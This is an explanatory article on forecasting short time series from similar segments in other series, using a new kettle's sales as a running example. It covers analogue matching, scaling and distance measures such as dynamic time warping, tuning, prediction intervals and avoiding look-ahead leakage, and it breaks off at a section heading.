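# Forecasting a short series from similar patterns in other series

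## The idea and the problem of short series

Cross-series analogue forecasting predicts how a series of measurements will continue from what other series did after a similar stretch. The forecaster searches a collection of other histories for stretches that resemble the latest observations of the series, then averages the values that followed them. The approach comes from the "method of analogues" in meteorology, and forecasters have applied it to sales and epidemics, among other things. It seems most attractive for a series with very little history of its own, since many forecasting methods rely on that history alone.

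Suppose a retailer began selling a kettle in March. The kettle's monthly sales through October were 100, 110, 125, 120, 125, 140, 130 and 140, and the buyer now has to order stock for November, December and January. The retailer also has five full years of monthly sales for each of 300 other products. Can the buyer learn more about the kettle's winter sales from those 300 histories than from the kettle's own eight figures?

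### What eight observations leave open

The eight figures form a time series, which *Know your time series*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, defines as "a sequence of similar measurements taken at regular intervals". The kettle's sales are the target series, the one the buyer wants to forecast. The forecast horizon, written h, is how far ahead the forecast reaches, here three months. Forecasters usually describe a series as a level with other components added to it. *Time series components*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a trend as a predictable rise or fall of that level. Seasonality is a pattern tied to the calendar that recurs at a fixed frequency, such as a peak every December. *Time series patterns* distinguishes it from cycles, like those of the economy, which have no fixed length. Noise is the remaining random variation, which no forecast can anticipate.

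The kettle's monthly sales rose by 40 units between March and October. These eight numbers fit several explanations. The rise may be a trend, in which case sales should be higher still in January, or it may be the run-up to Christmas, in which case they should slump. A few months may also have been good by chance.

The usual tool is a within-series model, which is fitted only to the target's own history. One kind is exponential smoothing, which dates from the late 1950s. Gerbing (2024), in *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, calls it perhaps the most widely used forecasting method. Its forecasts are weighted averages of past observations, with weights that decay exponentially with age (*Exponential smoothing*). A smoothing parameter sets the speed of the decay. At 0.3, the latest month gets a weight of 0.3, the month before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. Fuller versions also track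 a trend and a set of seasonal adjustments, each with its own parameter. The software typically picks the parameter values that would have given the smallest errors over the known months.

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is the other standard family of models. If a series drifts, the forecaster first differences it, which means replacing the observations with their changes. For the kettle the changes are +10, +15, −5, +5, +15, −10 and +10. The model expresses each change as a weighted sum of the last few changes and forecast errors, and the forecaster has to estimate the weights.

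Seven changes are very little data for estimating a weight. The correlation between one change and the next in the kettle's record is about −0.48, which suggests that a good month tends to precede a poor one. But the rough margin of error for such a correlation is two divided by the square root of the number of observations, or about 0.75 here, so the true value could be strongly negative, zero or mildly positive. One odd month can also change the estimate a lot. Thomakos and colleagues (2022) warn in *ShoTS Forecasting* that each data point matters much more when there are few of them, and that this can lead to biased forecasts.

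The number of observations needed to fit a model depends on how many parameters the model has and how noisy the data are, according to *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight. The post rejects every rule of thumb, including the popular minimum of 30 for ARIMA. With ordinary estimation, there must at least be more observations than parameters. Hyndman also ran an automatic ARIMA routine on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a well-known forecasting contest. The routine scores candidate models with a criterion that penalises each extra parameter. It chose a model with no parameters for 32 series, one parameter for 95, and more than one for the other 17.

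A within-series model can cope with a short record by becoming very simple. With no parameters, it is a random walk, which forecasts the last value, 140 kettles, for every future month. A simple model can still be hard to beat because there is so little in it to get wrong.

Even a simple method can't learn a yearly pattern from a history that leaves out some calendar months. Seasonal exponential smoothing needs at least 17 monthly observations, according to *Know your time series*, and Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, note that reaching such a minimum doesn't ensure adequate estimates if the data are noisy. Hyndman (2018), in *Seasonal decomposition of short time series*, offers a partial solution. He fitted a 20-month series using one or two smooth waves instead of a separate effect for each calendar month, which takes far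 fewer parameters. This works if the seasonal pattern is smooth, but his series included every calendar month at least once, while the kettle has no data for November, December, January or February.

Forecast Pro, a commercial forecasting package, fits trends but not seasonality to records of more than four points but less than two years. It would treat the kettle's rise as a trend and continue it into January. Its manual warns that forecasts are likely to be poor if the data are seasonal, and suggests estimating the seasonal pattern from longer series that share it. For a new variant in an existing category, *Know your time series* similarly recommends borrowing the category's trend and seasonality. Both remedies take the missing information from other products, which statisticians call pooling.

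### Four ways to forecast the kettle

The within-series model is one of four broad options open to the buyer. It uses eight numbers and ignores the 300 other products.

The buyer could instead look for within-series analogues, which are earlier stretches of the target's own past that resemble its latest stretch. This makes sense with a long record. For example, *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, describes how forecasters compare this year's sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific with those of earlier years to find the closest matches. For the kettle, with only eight months of sales, it is nearly hopeless. Suppose the buyer wants to match the last four months (a segment length L of 4) and see the three months that followed each match. Each usable segment then takes up seven consecutive months. The kettle's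 history contains only two of these, and they share six of their seven months. In *Déjà vu*, Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2019) tried within-series matching with a ready-made software package and got very poor forecasts, even though their series were mostly much longer than the kettle's. The package could not run at all on limited histories.

Cross-series analogues use the same kind of match but search a library of other products' histories. Five years of monthly sales contain 54 seven-month segments, so 300 products supply N = 16,200 of them. The buyer finds the k segments whose first four months look most like the kettle's July to October (the analogues) and averages their last three months (the continuations). The buyer doesn't have to estimate a trend or a seasonal effect for the kettle if the closest matches also run from July to October, because their continuations then cover November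 to January. If the matches come from other times of year, the buyer still doesn't need to estimate a trend but has to deal with the season separately.

A global model also draws on all 300 products, but it fits one set of parameters to all of them. Yohou's *How to Handle Short Series*, a page from a software manual, recommends training a single model on all the series when each is short and the collection is large. It adds that the shared model may do worse than individual ones if the series are structurally different. An analogue search can ignore the products that don't resemble the kettle, but it runs a similar risk because four months of data may be too little to tell which products those are.

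### Scoring the forecasts

To compare these options across many series, a forecaster needs an error measure that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. An average error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30, as *Error measures*, from the same demand-forecasting textbook, points out. Percentages are an obvious fix, but they break down when actual sales are zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, instead:

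MASE = (average absolute error of the forecast) ÷ (average absolute error of a naive forecast over the known history)

The naive forecast for each month is the previous month's sales, so its errors are the month-to-month changes. For the kettle, their absolute values are 10, 15, 5, 5, 15, 10 and 10, which average 10. Suppose the buyer forecasts 145, 150 and 155 for the winter and actual sales are 149, 158 and 167. The errors are 4, 8 and 12, which average 8, so the MASE (lower is better) is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

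A method can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than the naive forecast, because the denominator measures errors one month ahead and forecasts for three months ahead are usually harder. In this example, a buyer who had repeated October's 140 would have made errors of 9, 18 and 27, for a MASE of 1.8.

Short series also make MASE harder to use. Many studies, including Kang and colleagues', use a seasonal version whose denominator comes from a naive forecast that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. The kettle has less than a year of data, so this denominator can't be calculated for it. The ordinary denominator can, but it is based on only seven changes, and if those happened to be small, every method will look bad. The MASE for one short series is therefore weak evidence, and averages over many series are more trustworthy.

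### Where the idea came from

The word "analogue" comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In 1969 he searched past weather records for pairs of days in different years when the atmosphere had been in nearly the same state. Platzer and Chapron describe how he measured predictability by tracking how fast the two states diverged. That speed indicates how soon a small error in today's observations will spoil a forecast.

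In the 1980s, physicists studying chaos began to use nearest neighbours for prediction, and in 1990 the ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May applied the technique to records of measles, chickenpox and plankton. *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods* explains the reasoning behind such methods. If a process is deterministic, its present state determines what comes next. If it is also continuous, nearby states lead to nearby successors. So if a past sequence is close to the current one, what followed it should be close to what comes next, at least for a while.

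That argument concerns one process observed at different times. The atmosphere obeys the same physics in every year of the record, but no known law governs the sales of both kettles and toasters. To forecast one product's sales from the other's, the buyer has to assume that products with similar recent sales will continue to sell similarly, and only data can show how well that assumption holds.

Viboud and colleagues (2003) brought the method to epidemiology in *Prediction of the spread of influenza epidemics by the method of analogues*. They forecast influenza in France and its 21 administrative regions from a long record, 938 consecutive weeks (18 years) of surveillance, according to *Learning from the past*, a later paper on COVID-19. France's surveillance network later used the method for flu-like illness and acute diarrhoea, according to its website, Sentiweb. But the method worked poorly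 without enough history. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* that it was impractical in the first months of COVID-19, when nobody had a library of past outbreaks of the disease.

Meanwhile, people who had to forecast with little or no history had also turned to analogies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list past cases that resembled a current conflict, rate how similar each was, and match the outcomes of those cases to the possible outcomes of the new one. An administrator then turned the lists into a forecast. Over eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were accurate. Experts without the procedure were accurate 32% of the time, little better than chance. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest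 one, the figure was 60%. The experts judged similarity themselves, and there were no time series to match. In the same year, the practitioners' journal Foresight ran a special feature on short seasonal series (Foresight, 2007), which included an article by Michael Leonard on forecasting them with the help of aggregate and analogous series.

Kang and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in 2021, combined the two lines of research. They cited structured analogies as their motivation, but replaced the experts' judgment with a distance calculation and searched thousands of other series. Earlier researchers had shared information between series in other ways, for instance by estimating one seasonal pattern for a whole product group. As far as Kang and colleagues knew, nobody had compared the series directly with each other, without first reducing each one to a list of summary features.

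### Two claims about when it helps

Kang and colleagues suggested two conditions under which their method should be most useful, and gave plausible arguments for both. The first is that the target series is short. Cross-series analogues help if they give a lower error than a within-series model would. All methods may get worse as the series gets shorter, so the relevant measure is how the gap between the two errors changes with length. Kang and colleagues reasoned that a short history leaves too little to learn from similarities within the series. This is hard to dispute as an argument against within-series analogues, since the kettle's history contains only two overlapping segments, but it is much weaker against exponential smoothing, because a model with one parameter can run on eight points. A short target also makes matching less reliable, because L cannot exceed the target's length and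 a four-month pattern may resemble thousands of segments that were followed by very different values.

The other claim is that the method helps most when the library is homogeneous, meaning that series with similar recent patterns tend to continue in similar ways. Kang and colleagues gave the example of a distinct category of products at one retailer, and they advised companies to build the library from their own data or their own sector. They didn't test this advice, and they left matching the library to the target's industry for future work.

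The result of such a test is uncertain because narrowing the library also shrinks it. If the buyer keeps only the 20 kitchen appliances among the 300 products, N falls from 16,200 segments to 1,080, and the best remaining matches will usually be less close. Restricting the search helps only if appliances continue enough more like the kettle than other products do to make up for the poorer matches.

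## How a cross-series analogue forecast is made

Once the forecaster has a library of other histories, Kang and colleagues make the forecast in seven steps:

1. Remove the seasonal pattern from any series that has one.
2. Smooth the series to take out noise.
3. Scale the series so that large and small ones are comparable.
4. Measure the distance between the target and each library segment.
5. Average the continuations of the k closest segments.
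6. Convert the average back to the target's scale.
7. Put the target's seasonal pattern back.

Steps 4 and 5 produce the forecast. The other steps let the forecaster compare a product that sells 50 units a month with one that sells 5,000, or a product that peaks in December with one that peaks in July.

### A small example

Suppose a product sold 40, 44, 48 and 50 units in the last four months, and the forecaster wants to forecast the next two (so L = 4 and h = 2). Suppose also that sales have no seasonal pattern and little noise, so the forecaster can skip steps 1, 2 and 7. The library holds five segments, A to E. For step 3, the forecaster divides every value in a segment by the last of its four matched values.

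| Series | Values to match | After scaling | Distance | Continuation | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40, 44, 48, 50 | 0.80, 0.88, 0.96, 1 | | unknown | |
| A | 160, 180, 190, 200 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1 | 0.03 | 206, 210 | 1.03, 1.05 |
| B | 16.8, 17.6, 19, 20 | 0.84, 0.88, 0.95, 1 | 0.05 | 20.2, 20 | 1.01, 1.00 |
| C | 76, 86, 97, 100 | 0.76, 0.86, 0.97, 1 | 0.07 | 108, 112 | 1.08, 1.12 |
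| D | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 10, 9 | 1.00, 0.90 |
| E | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 1.765 | 60, 70 | 1.50, 1.75 |

The distance here is the sum of the absolute gaps between the scaled values. For A the gaps are 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.03.

With k = 3, the analogues are A, B and C. Their scaled continuations for the first month are 1.03, 1.01 and 1.08, which average 1.04. Multiplying by the target's last value, 50, gives a forecast of 52.0. The same calculation for the second month gives 52.8.

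With k = 5, the forecasts jump to 56.2 and 58.2. Nearly all of the jump comes from E, whose sales had risen eightfold over four months while the target's had risen by a quarter. E is a very poor match, but a plain average gives it the same weight as A. Taking the median of the five continuations instead gives forecasts of 51.5 and 52.5, the same as the median with k = 3.

### Building the library

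Kang and colleagues match on the target's whole history, so L is the target's length. They cut each library series down to its last L + h values and drop any series shorter than that. Each series therefore supplies at most one segment.

The alternative is a sliding window, which takes a segment starting at every possible month. A series of T observations then supplies T − L − h + 1 segments. In *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R*, Martínez, Frías and colleagues show that 132 monthly observations yield 120 segments, each with twelve months plus the month that followed. In the kettle example, each product supplies 54 seven-month segments this way instead of one.

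A larger library makes close matches more likely, but the segments are not independent. Two segments that start a month apart in the same series share six of their seven months, so if one is a close match, the other often is too. Ten analogues may therefore describe only two or three separate episodes. To reduce this overlap, the forecaster can require a minimum gap between analogues from one series or take only the best match from each series. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap for within-series searches, the Theiler window, which excludes the moments just before the forecast.

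The two kinds of library also differ in how they align calendar months. If all the retailer's records end in October and the buyer matches on the kettle's full eight months, the whole-series approach compares the kettle's March to October with other products' December to July. Those products' continuations run from August to October, although the buyer needs November to January. This is fine if the buyer has first removed the seasonal pattern from every series. With a sliding window, the buyer can instead keep only segments that run from July to October. Each product has four such segments with a full continuation, so the library shrinks from 16,200 segments to 1,200, but the continuations include the Christmas peak.

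Arslan, Dağıdır and Işlak (2023), in *An overview of time series point and interval forecasting based on similarity*, tested this kind of calendar filter on traffic. They forecast the number of vehicles passing a sensor on a Californian freeway in the next 15 minutes from similar stretches in the sensor's own past. Keeping only matches from within 45 minutes of the same time of day reduced the average error of their basic version from 47.8 vehicles to 45.8. They had over a year of data at 15-minute intervals, so they still had enough after discarding most of it.

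Forecasters don't have to assemble a library from scratch. kl-lab's R package dejavu runs Kang and colleagues' method on either a ready-made collection of series from forecasting competitions or the user's own folder of series. When no real histories exist, as in a new epidemic, Murph and colleagues use synthetic ones.

### Taking out the season and the noise

Two products with the same underlying growth can look different if one sells best in summer and the other at Christmas. Removing the seasonal patterns gives the target more potential matches.

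Kang and colleagues remove seasonality with STL, a standard procedure that splits a series into a trend, a seasonal component and a remainder that add up to the original. An additive split suits a product that sells 20 extra units every December, but many products sell 20% more instead. Kang and colleagues therefore apply a Box-Cox transformation first, which replaces each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with log x when λ is zero. Logarithms turn percentage effects into fixed amounts, and values of λ between 0 and 1 do so partially. After subtracting the seasonal component, they reverse the transformation. In step 7 they add the target's seasonal component back to the forecast, using the latest year estimated for that component and repeating it if the horizon is longer than a year.

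They adjust only series that pass a test for seasonality. Write r_i for the correlation between each observation and the one i periods before it, and s for the number of periods in a cycle, which is 12 for monthly data. A series of n observations counts as seasonal if

|r_s| > 1.645 × √[(1 + 2(r_1² + … + r_{s−1}²)) / n]

The factor 1.645 corresponds to 90% confidence. With 36 months of data and no correlation at the shorter lags, the threshold is about 0.27. Kang and colleagues treat series shorter than three full cycles (36 months) as non-seasonal without testing them.

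This precaution is reasonable, since two high Decembers could be chance, but it causes a problem for the short targets that the method should help. A library segment includes its continuation, so it is h observations longer than the target. Kang and colleagues forecast monthly series 18 months ahead. If the target has 30 months of data, the library segments have 48, so the method tests them and may remove their seasonal pattern but leaves the target's in place. A seasonal rise at the end of the target can then look like a trend, and step 7 has no seasonal pattern to restore. The same mismatch affects every monthly target with 18 to 35 observations.

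The kettle's series is far too short for the test, and so are the 11-month segments the buyer would match it with. The buyer would do better to estimate each library product's seasonal pattern from its full five years before cutting any segments, then adjust the kettle's series with the average pattern of similar products. This brings back some of the modelling that an analogue search is supposed to avoid, and the adjustment will be wrong if kettles have a different seasonal pattern from those products.

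Next, Kang and colleagues smooth what remains with Loess, which replaces each observation with a weighted average of the observations around it. The trend that STL already produced is less suitable because it is on the transformed scale, where steady percentage growth and growth by a fixed amount can look alike. Separate smoothing also treats seasonal and non-seasonal series the same way.

Smoothing removes unusual months that would spoil an otherwise good match. It also gives a more reliable last value, which matters because every forecast is a multiple of that value. If a one-off bulk order had raised the target's last month to 55 in the small example, A, B and C would still be the three closest segments, but the first forecast would be 57.2 instead of 52.0.

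Smoothing is least reliable at the last observation of the short series, because that observation has neighbours on only one side. The last matched value in a library segment is also followed by later values, since the segment's continuation is known. To treat the two alike, the forecaster should smooth the matched part of each library segment without using those later values.

### Levels, ratios or changes

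Kang and colleagues divide each series by its last observation because that observation is the most important one for a forecast. Every scaled series then ends at 1, and its later values show growth or decline from that point. Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the M4 competition, a 2018 contest with 100,000 series, scaled its data in a similar way. Dividing by the mean or the maximum would also make sizes comparable, but the matched segments would end at different values and the forecast could start with a jump.

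The choice of similar segments depends on how the forecaster scales the series. The first three columns of the table below show the absolute distance from the target to each segment in the small example, using the raw values, the ratios to the last value and the month-to-month changes. A smaller distance means a closer match. The fourth column shows each segment's correlation with the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

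| Segment | Raw levels | Ratios | Changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 548 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.990 |
| B | 108.6 | 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.985 |
| C | 177 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.997 |
| D | 142 | 0.36 | 10 | undefined |
| E | 107 | 1.765 | 25 | 0.911 |

On raw levels, E is the best match and A the worst, the reverse of the ranking on ratios. A forecaster who copied E's continuation would predict sales of 60 and 70. Matching on raw levels makes sense when a given level means much the same thing every time, as the number of cars does at Arslan and colleagues' freeway sensor. It rarely makes sense across products with different sales volumes.

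B is the closest match on changes, and its next two changes give forecasts of 50.2 and 50.0. Changes suit quantities with an arbitrary zero, such as temperature, because a rise from 10 to 11 degrees isn't meaningfully 10% growth. They also work for series that contain zeros, where dividing by the last value can fail. For sales, though, a rise of 10 units means something different for a product that sells 50 a month than for one that sells 5,000.

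Correlation ignores both the level of a series and the size of its swings, so it compares only shapes. C is the best match by this measure. The forecaster then has to rescale C's continuation to the target's mean and standard deviation, which gives forecasts of 52.9 and 54.5. Correlation can mislead because movements of very different sizes can have the same shape. A series of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,002.5 has a correlation of exactly 1 with the target, although it grew by only 0.25% while the target grew by 25%.

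Matching on shape without rescaling is worse still. When Arslan and colleagues chose matches by correlation and averaged the raw values that followed, their error was 130.6 vehicles, compared with 48.4 for ordinary distance. The matches had the right shape but were at the wrong level. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025) avoids this by subtracting each segment's last value from the segment and its continuation. This doesn't affect the correlations, but it expresses the continuation as a change from the present level.

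Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics*, call segments "pseudo-similar" if they are close to the target in value but move differently. Their model compares segments by their values, their changes and their mix of fast and slow waves, and combines the three comparisons using learned weights.

### Measuring distance

After scaling, the forecaster needs a single number for how far apart two segments are. Write x_1, …, x_L for the target and z_1, …, z_L for a library segment. The absolute distance is the sum of the gaps:

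|x_1 − z_1| + … + |x_L − z_L|

The Euclidean distance squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root:

√[(x_1 − z_1)² + … + (x_L − z_L)²]

Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. In the small example, the Euclidean distances are 0.022, 0.041, 0.046, 0.237 and 1.032, so the ranking stays the same. Arslan and colleagues did slightly better with a version that gives later observations more weight (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for L = 4). If the forecaster has divided by the last value, the largest weight has no effect, because the last gap is always zero.

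Both distances compare the first month with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If two products went through the same rise but one started a month later, every month of the rise adds to the distance. Dynamic time warping (DTW) tolerates such shifts better because it can pair one observation with several in the other sequence, as long as the pairs stay in order. It uses the pairing with the lowest total gap.

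The calculation fills in a grid. D(v, w) is the lowest total for aligning the first v values of the target with the first w values of the library segment. It starts from D(1, 1) = |x_1 − z_1|, and each further cell follows from its neighbours:

D(v, w) = |x_v − z_w| + the smallest of D(v, w−1), D(v−1, w−1) and D(v−1, w)

A cell on the edge of the grid uses only the neighbours that exist. The DTW distance is the last cell, D(L, L).

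Take a target of 6, 8, 10, 10 and a library segment of 6, 7, 8, 10. The absolute distance is 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The grid for DTW has the target's values down the side and the segment's along the top:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **8** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **10** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **10** | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

For example, the cell for 8 and 7 has a gap of 1, and the smallest total among its neighbours is 0, so its value is 1. The bottom right cell holds the DTW distance, which is also 1. The alignment pairs 6 with 6, 8 with both 7 and 8, and both of the target's 10s with the segment's single 10. Only the pairing of 8 with 7 adds to the distance.

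In the example, the target has stopped growing, whereas the library segment has just risen by a quarter in one month. DTW treats them as nearly the same because it can stretch the last value, but this difference may matter most for the forecast. Kang and colleagues also copy the continuation month for month, even though DTW can stretch the matched part. If the library product was moving at half the target's pace, its continuation will be too slow.

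In Kang and colleagues' tests, DTW gave slightly lower errors than the simpler distances, and they argue that it is more robust to noise and outliers. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"*, call DTW quite sensitive to outliers. The two views are easier to reconcile if the noise shifts a pattern in time, because warping can correct for that. But DTW still has to pair a lone spike with some point in the other sequence, and stretching doesn't help if that sequence has no spike.

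Neubauer and Filzmoser use a variant of DTW for series of different lengths. Ordinary DTW matches the first observations of the two series to each other, and the last observations to each other. Their variant lets the match start and end anywhere in the library series, so a short target can match any stretch of a longer series. If the best match reaches the end of a library series, no observations follow it, so that series can't contribute to a pure analogue forecast.

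### Averaging the continuations

Analogues with nearly the same past can still diverge later. A, B and C in the small example were all within 0.07 of the target, yet two months later they were up 5%, unchanged and up 12%. Averaging their continuations reduces the influence of any one of them. The mean uses all the information, but a case like E can distort it. Kang and colleagues chose the median, which a single extreme continuation can hardly move.

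One compromise is to drop the extremes and average the rest. Arslan and colleagues got a small improvement, from 47.8 to 47.4 vehicles, by removing the highest and lowest candidates. In the small example with k = 5, removing one candidate from each end gives 52.0 and 52.8 again, because D and E are the extremes in both months.

The forecaster can also give closer analogues more weight. If each weight is one divided by the distance, the forecasts with k = 5 are 51.9 and 52.5, since E gets less than 1% of the total weight. Martínez and colleagues point out that weighting makes the choice of k less important. Their software uses one divided by the squared distance, which favours the closest match even more. Both formulas divide by zero when a library segment matches perfectly, so the software then copies that segment's continuation. *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*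 (2026) uses a Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow a bell curve and stay finite even at zero distance.

All these weights are based on the assumption that the segment with the most similar past will also have the most similar future. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) rejects that assumption and trains a model to rank segments by how useful their continuations are likely to be.

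### Choosing L and k

If k is small, one odd continuation can spoil the forecast, but a large k brings in segments that don't resemble the target. Segment length involves a similar choice. Two months of growth match thousands of segments that have little else in common, but few segments will match twelve months closely, and the earliest of those months may no longer matter.

A popular rule sets k to the square root of the number of segments, which would be 127 for the kettle's 16,200 segments. Martínez and colleagues mention it as a fast option, while Neubauer and Filzmoser think such rules are unreasonable in many applications. The rule depends only on the size of the library, but k should depend on how many good matches the library contains.

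Rolling validation is a better way to choose L and k. The forecaster goes back to an earlier date, hides everything after it, makes a forecast and measures the error, then moves the date forward one period and repeats. Six hidden months provide six forecasts one month ahead, five two months ahead, and so on down to one six months ahead. The forecaster does this for many combinations of L and k and keeps the one with the lowest average error.

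Arslan and colleagues tried segment lengths (L) from 2 to 20 and values of k from 5 to 200. The best combination was L = 14, or three and a half hours of traffic, with k = 25. Errors rose steeply once L passed 15. The best combination's error was 45.5 vehicles in the months used for tuning and 47.8 in later months. Traffic may have become harder to predict, but some increase in error is normal because the combination that does best in tuning does so partly by luck. A fair test therefore needs data that wasn't used for tuning.

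Neubauer and Filzmoser choose the smallest k whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, to guard against picking a k that did best by chance. They applied this rule separately to each smart fridge in a set of weekly food-demand records. For four fridges they examined closely, the chosen k ranged from 1 to 20. One of the four could never have more than three neighbours, because its record was long and they accept only neighbours with longer histories than the series being forecast.

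Martínez and colleagues offer a way to avoid the choice, which is to make forecasts with several values of k and average them.

A short target series has too little data for tuning L and k. The kettle's eight months allow just two overlapping trial forecasts, so the buyer can run trials on the library products instead. For each one, the buyer pretends that only eight months of sales exist, up to some past October, and forecasts the following winter from the other products. The errors over hundreds of products are a reasonable guide to choosing L and k, provided that the kettle's sales behave like those of a typical library product.

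Tuning multiplies the computation the search requires. With absolute distance, a single search through 16,200 segments of four values takes only about 65,000 subtractions. DTW fills a grid of L × L cells for every segment, so its computation grows with the square of the length L. For a target with 108 months of history, the typical length in Kang and colleagues' monthly data, and a library of 48,000 series, DTW fills about 560 million cells, while absolute distance needs some 5 million subtractions. In practice, Kang and colleagues found that DTW took about 6 times as long as the simpler distances for yearly series, 10 times for quarterly and 27 times for monthly.

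Computing time matters to a large retailer that needs millions of forecasts a day. Kang and colleagues suggest reserving DTW for products that are both important and hard to forecast, and note that the searches are easy to run in parallel. Another option is to shortlist segments with a distance that is quick to compute, then compare only those with a slower one. Tajmouati, Wahbi and colleagues (2021), in *Applying k-nearest neighbors to time series forecasting*, narrow the set of segments during tuning, which also leaves fewer settings to try.

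### Prediction intervals

A buyer deciding how much stock to hold needs a range as well as a single number, and the forecaster can get that range directly from the continuations. They first convert each continuation to the target's scale, then sort the values for each future month. A 95% prediction interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these values.

A prediction interval needs more analogues than an average does. If the target's future value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the k continuations, the chance that it lands between the lowest and the highest is (k − 1)/(k + 1). This is only 50% for k = 3 and 67% for k = 5, and it reaches 95% at k = 39. In Arslan and colleagues' traffic data, intervals worked best with k = 60, compared with 25 for single forecasts. With k = 60, their nominal 95% intervals contained about 94% of the later observations.

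Kang and colleagues found that intervals taken straight from the continuations can be too narrow. They attribute this to the search selecting analogues that resemble each other. Scaling also understates the uncertainty, because it makes all the continuations start from the same point, as if the target's current level were known exactly. Continuations from smoothed series understate it too, because they lack the month-to-month noise that the target's actual sales will have.

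To widen the forecast interval, the method multiplies the lower limit by 1 − δ and the upper limit by 1 + δ, where δ is a calibration factor. With a δ of 0.05, an interval of 48 to 56 becomes 45.6 to 58.8.

To choose δ, they hide the target's last h observations, forecast them, and try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They keep the one with the best interval score. For a 95% interval, the score for each month is

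width of the interval + 40 × the distance by which the outcome missed it

and lower is better. They average it over the h months and, as with MASE, divide by the error of a seasonal naive forecast. If actual sales in the example were 60, the original interval would score 8 + 40 × 4 = 168 before that division. The wider one would score 13.2 + 40 × 1.2 = 61.2. Had sales been 54, the narrow interval would have won by 8 to 13.2.

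Even after calibration, Kang and colleagues' 95% intervals contained only 88.7% of outcomes for yearly series, 86.9% for quarterly and 90.5% for monthly. Calibration is also weakest for short targets. To calibrate an interval for the kettle, the buyer would have to hide August to October, match on the five months before, and choose δ from three outcomes. If all three fell inside the original interval, a δ of zero would score best, however unreliable the interval was. As with L and k, the buyer could get far more outcomes by using library products as stand-ins.

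The formula widens the interval in proportion to the level of the series, regardless of how much the continuations differ. If the lower limit is negative, as it can be for profits, multiplying it by 1 − δ moves it towards zero and narrows the interval.

### The look-ahead rule

An analogue can be used only if its continuation has been observed by the forecast date. If the buyer forecasts the kettle's next three months at the end of October, the matched part of a segment must end by July, because its continuation covers the following three months.

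Forecasters can easily break this rule when they test the method on old data. In live use they rarely can, because the later sales haven't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster tests the method on the winter of 2020, when the pandemic disrupted sales of many products. If the library includes other products' sales from that winter, their continuations already include the pandemic's effects. The method will then look very accurate in the test, but it won't be as accurate in live use.

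In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) took each of the contest's 4,227 daily series and searched all the series for the 14-day segment that correlated most highly with the target's last 14 days. If the correlation was at least 0.9999, they rescaled the 14 days after that segment and used them as the forecast. They set the threshold this high because 14-day segments can easily correlate by chance. For the remaining series, they used a combination of conventional models.

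The organisers published the series' starting dates only after the contest. Ingel and colleagues then found that 26% of their analogue forecasts had used data from the future. On the contest's error score, where a naive forecast gets 1, their corrected method scored 0.903 and the conventional models alone scored 0.995. Limiting the method to past data raised its score to 0.917.

Most of the gain remained after the date filter, but Ingel and colleagues conclude that faults in the data most likely explain the whole gain. They found series that repeated themselves, series that were shifted copies of others, and starting dates that were probably wrong, which makes the filter itself unreliable.

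A forecaster should therefore check a library for copied segments as well as checking its dates. The R package *tsdataleaks* (2024) searches a collection for segments that are identical, or that can be made identical by multiplying one of them by a constant and adding another constant. In the yearly data of the original M-competition, it found seven such cases, three of which would have helped an entrant forecast the hidden values.

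Ingel and colleagues want contests to publish dates so that entrants can obey the rule, but *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) recommends withholding them in contests like M4, where they may help entrants work out the actual future values. A company testing the method on its own records avoids this problem because it already knows the dates and can apply the filter.

The rule covers everything the forecaster estimates, including seasonal patterns, L, k and δ. It also covers revisions, so if a statistics office later corrected a figure, a fair test uses the figure available at the time. Arslan and colleagues follow the rule for their matches by giving each forecast its own library, which ends when the forecast is made.

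Kang and colleagues don't describe any check on dates. Their targets come from competitions whose results appeared in 1982 and 2000, and their library comes from the 2018 contest, so many of the continuations they averaged probably date from after the forecasts. This is harmless if the series merely show similar patterns at different times. But it would make the method look more accurate than it is if library series shared booms and recessions with the targets, or were later versions of the same records.

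## What theory and simulation say about when pooling helps

An analogue forecast depends on close matches. With L = 6 and h = 6, a series of 24 monthly observations has only 13 overlapping segments, while a library of 500 such series has 6,500. The number of segments needed depends on how many separate features of a segment have to match.

### How many segments a close match takes

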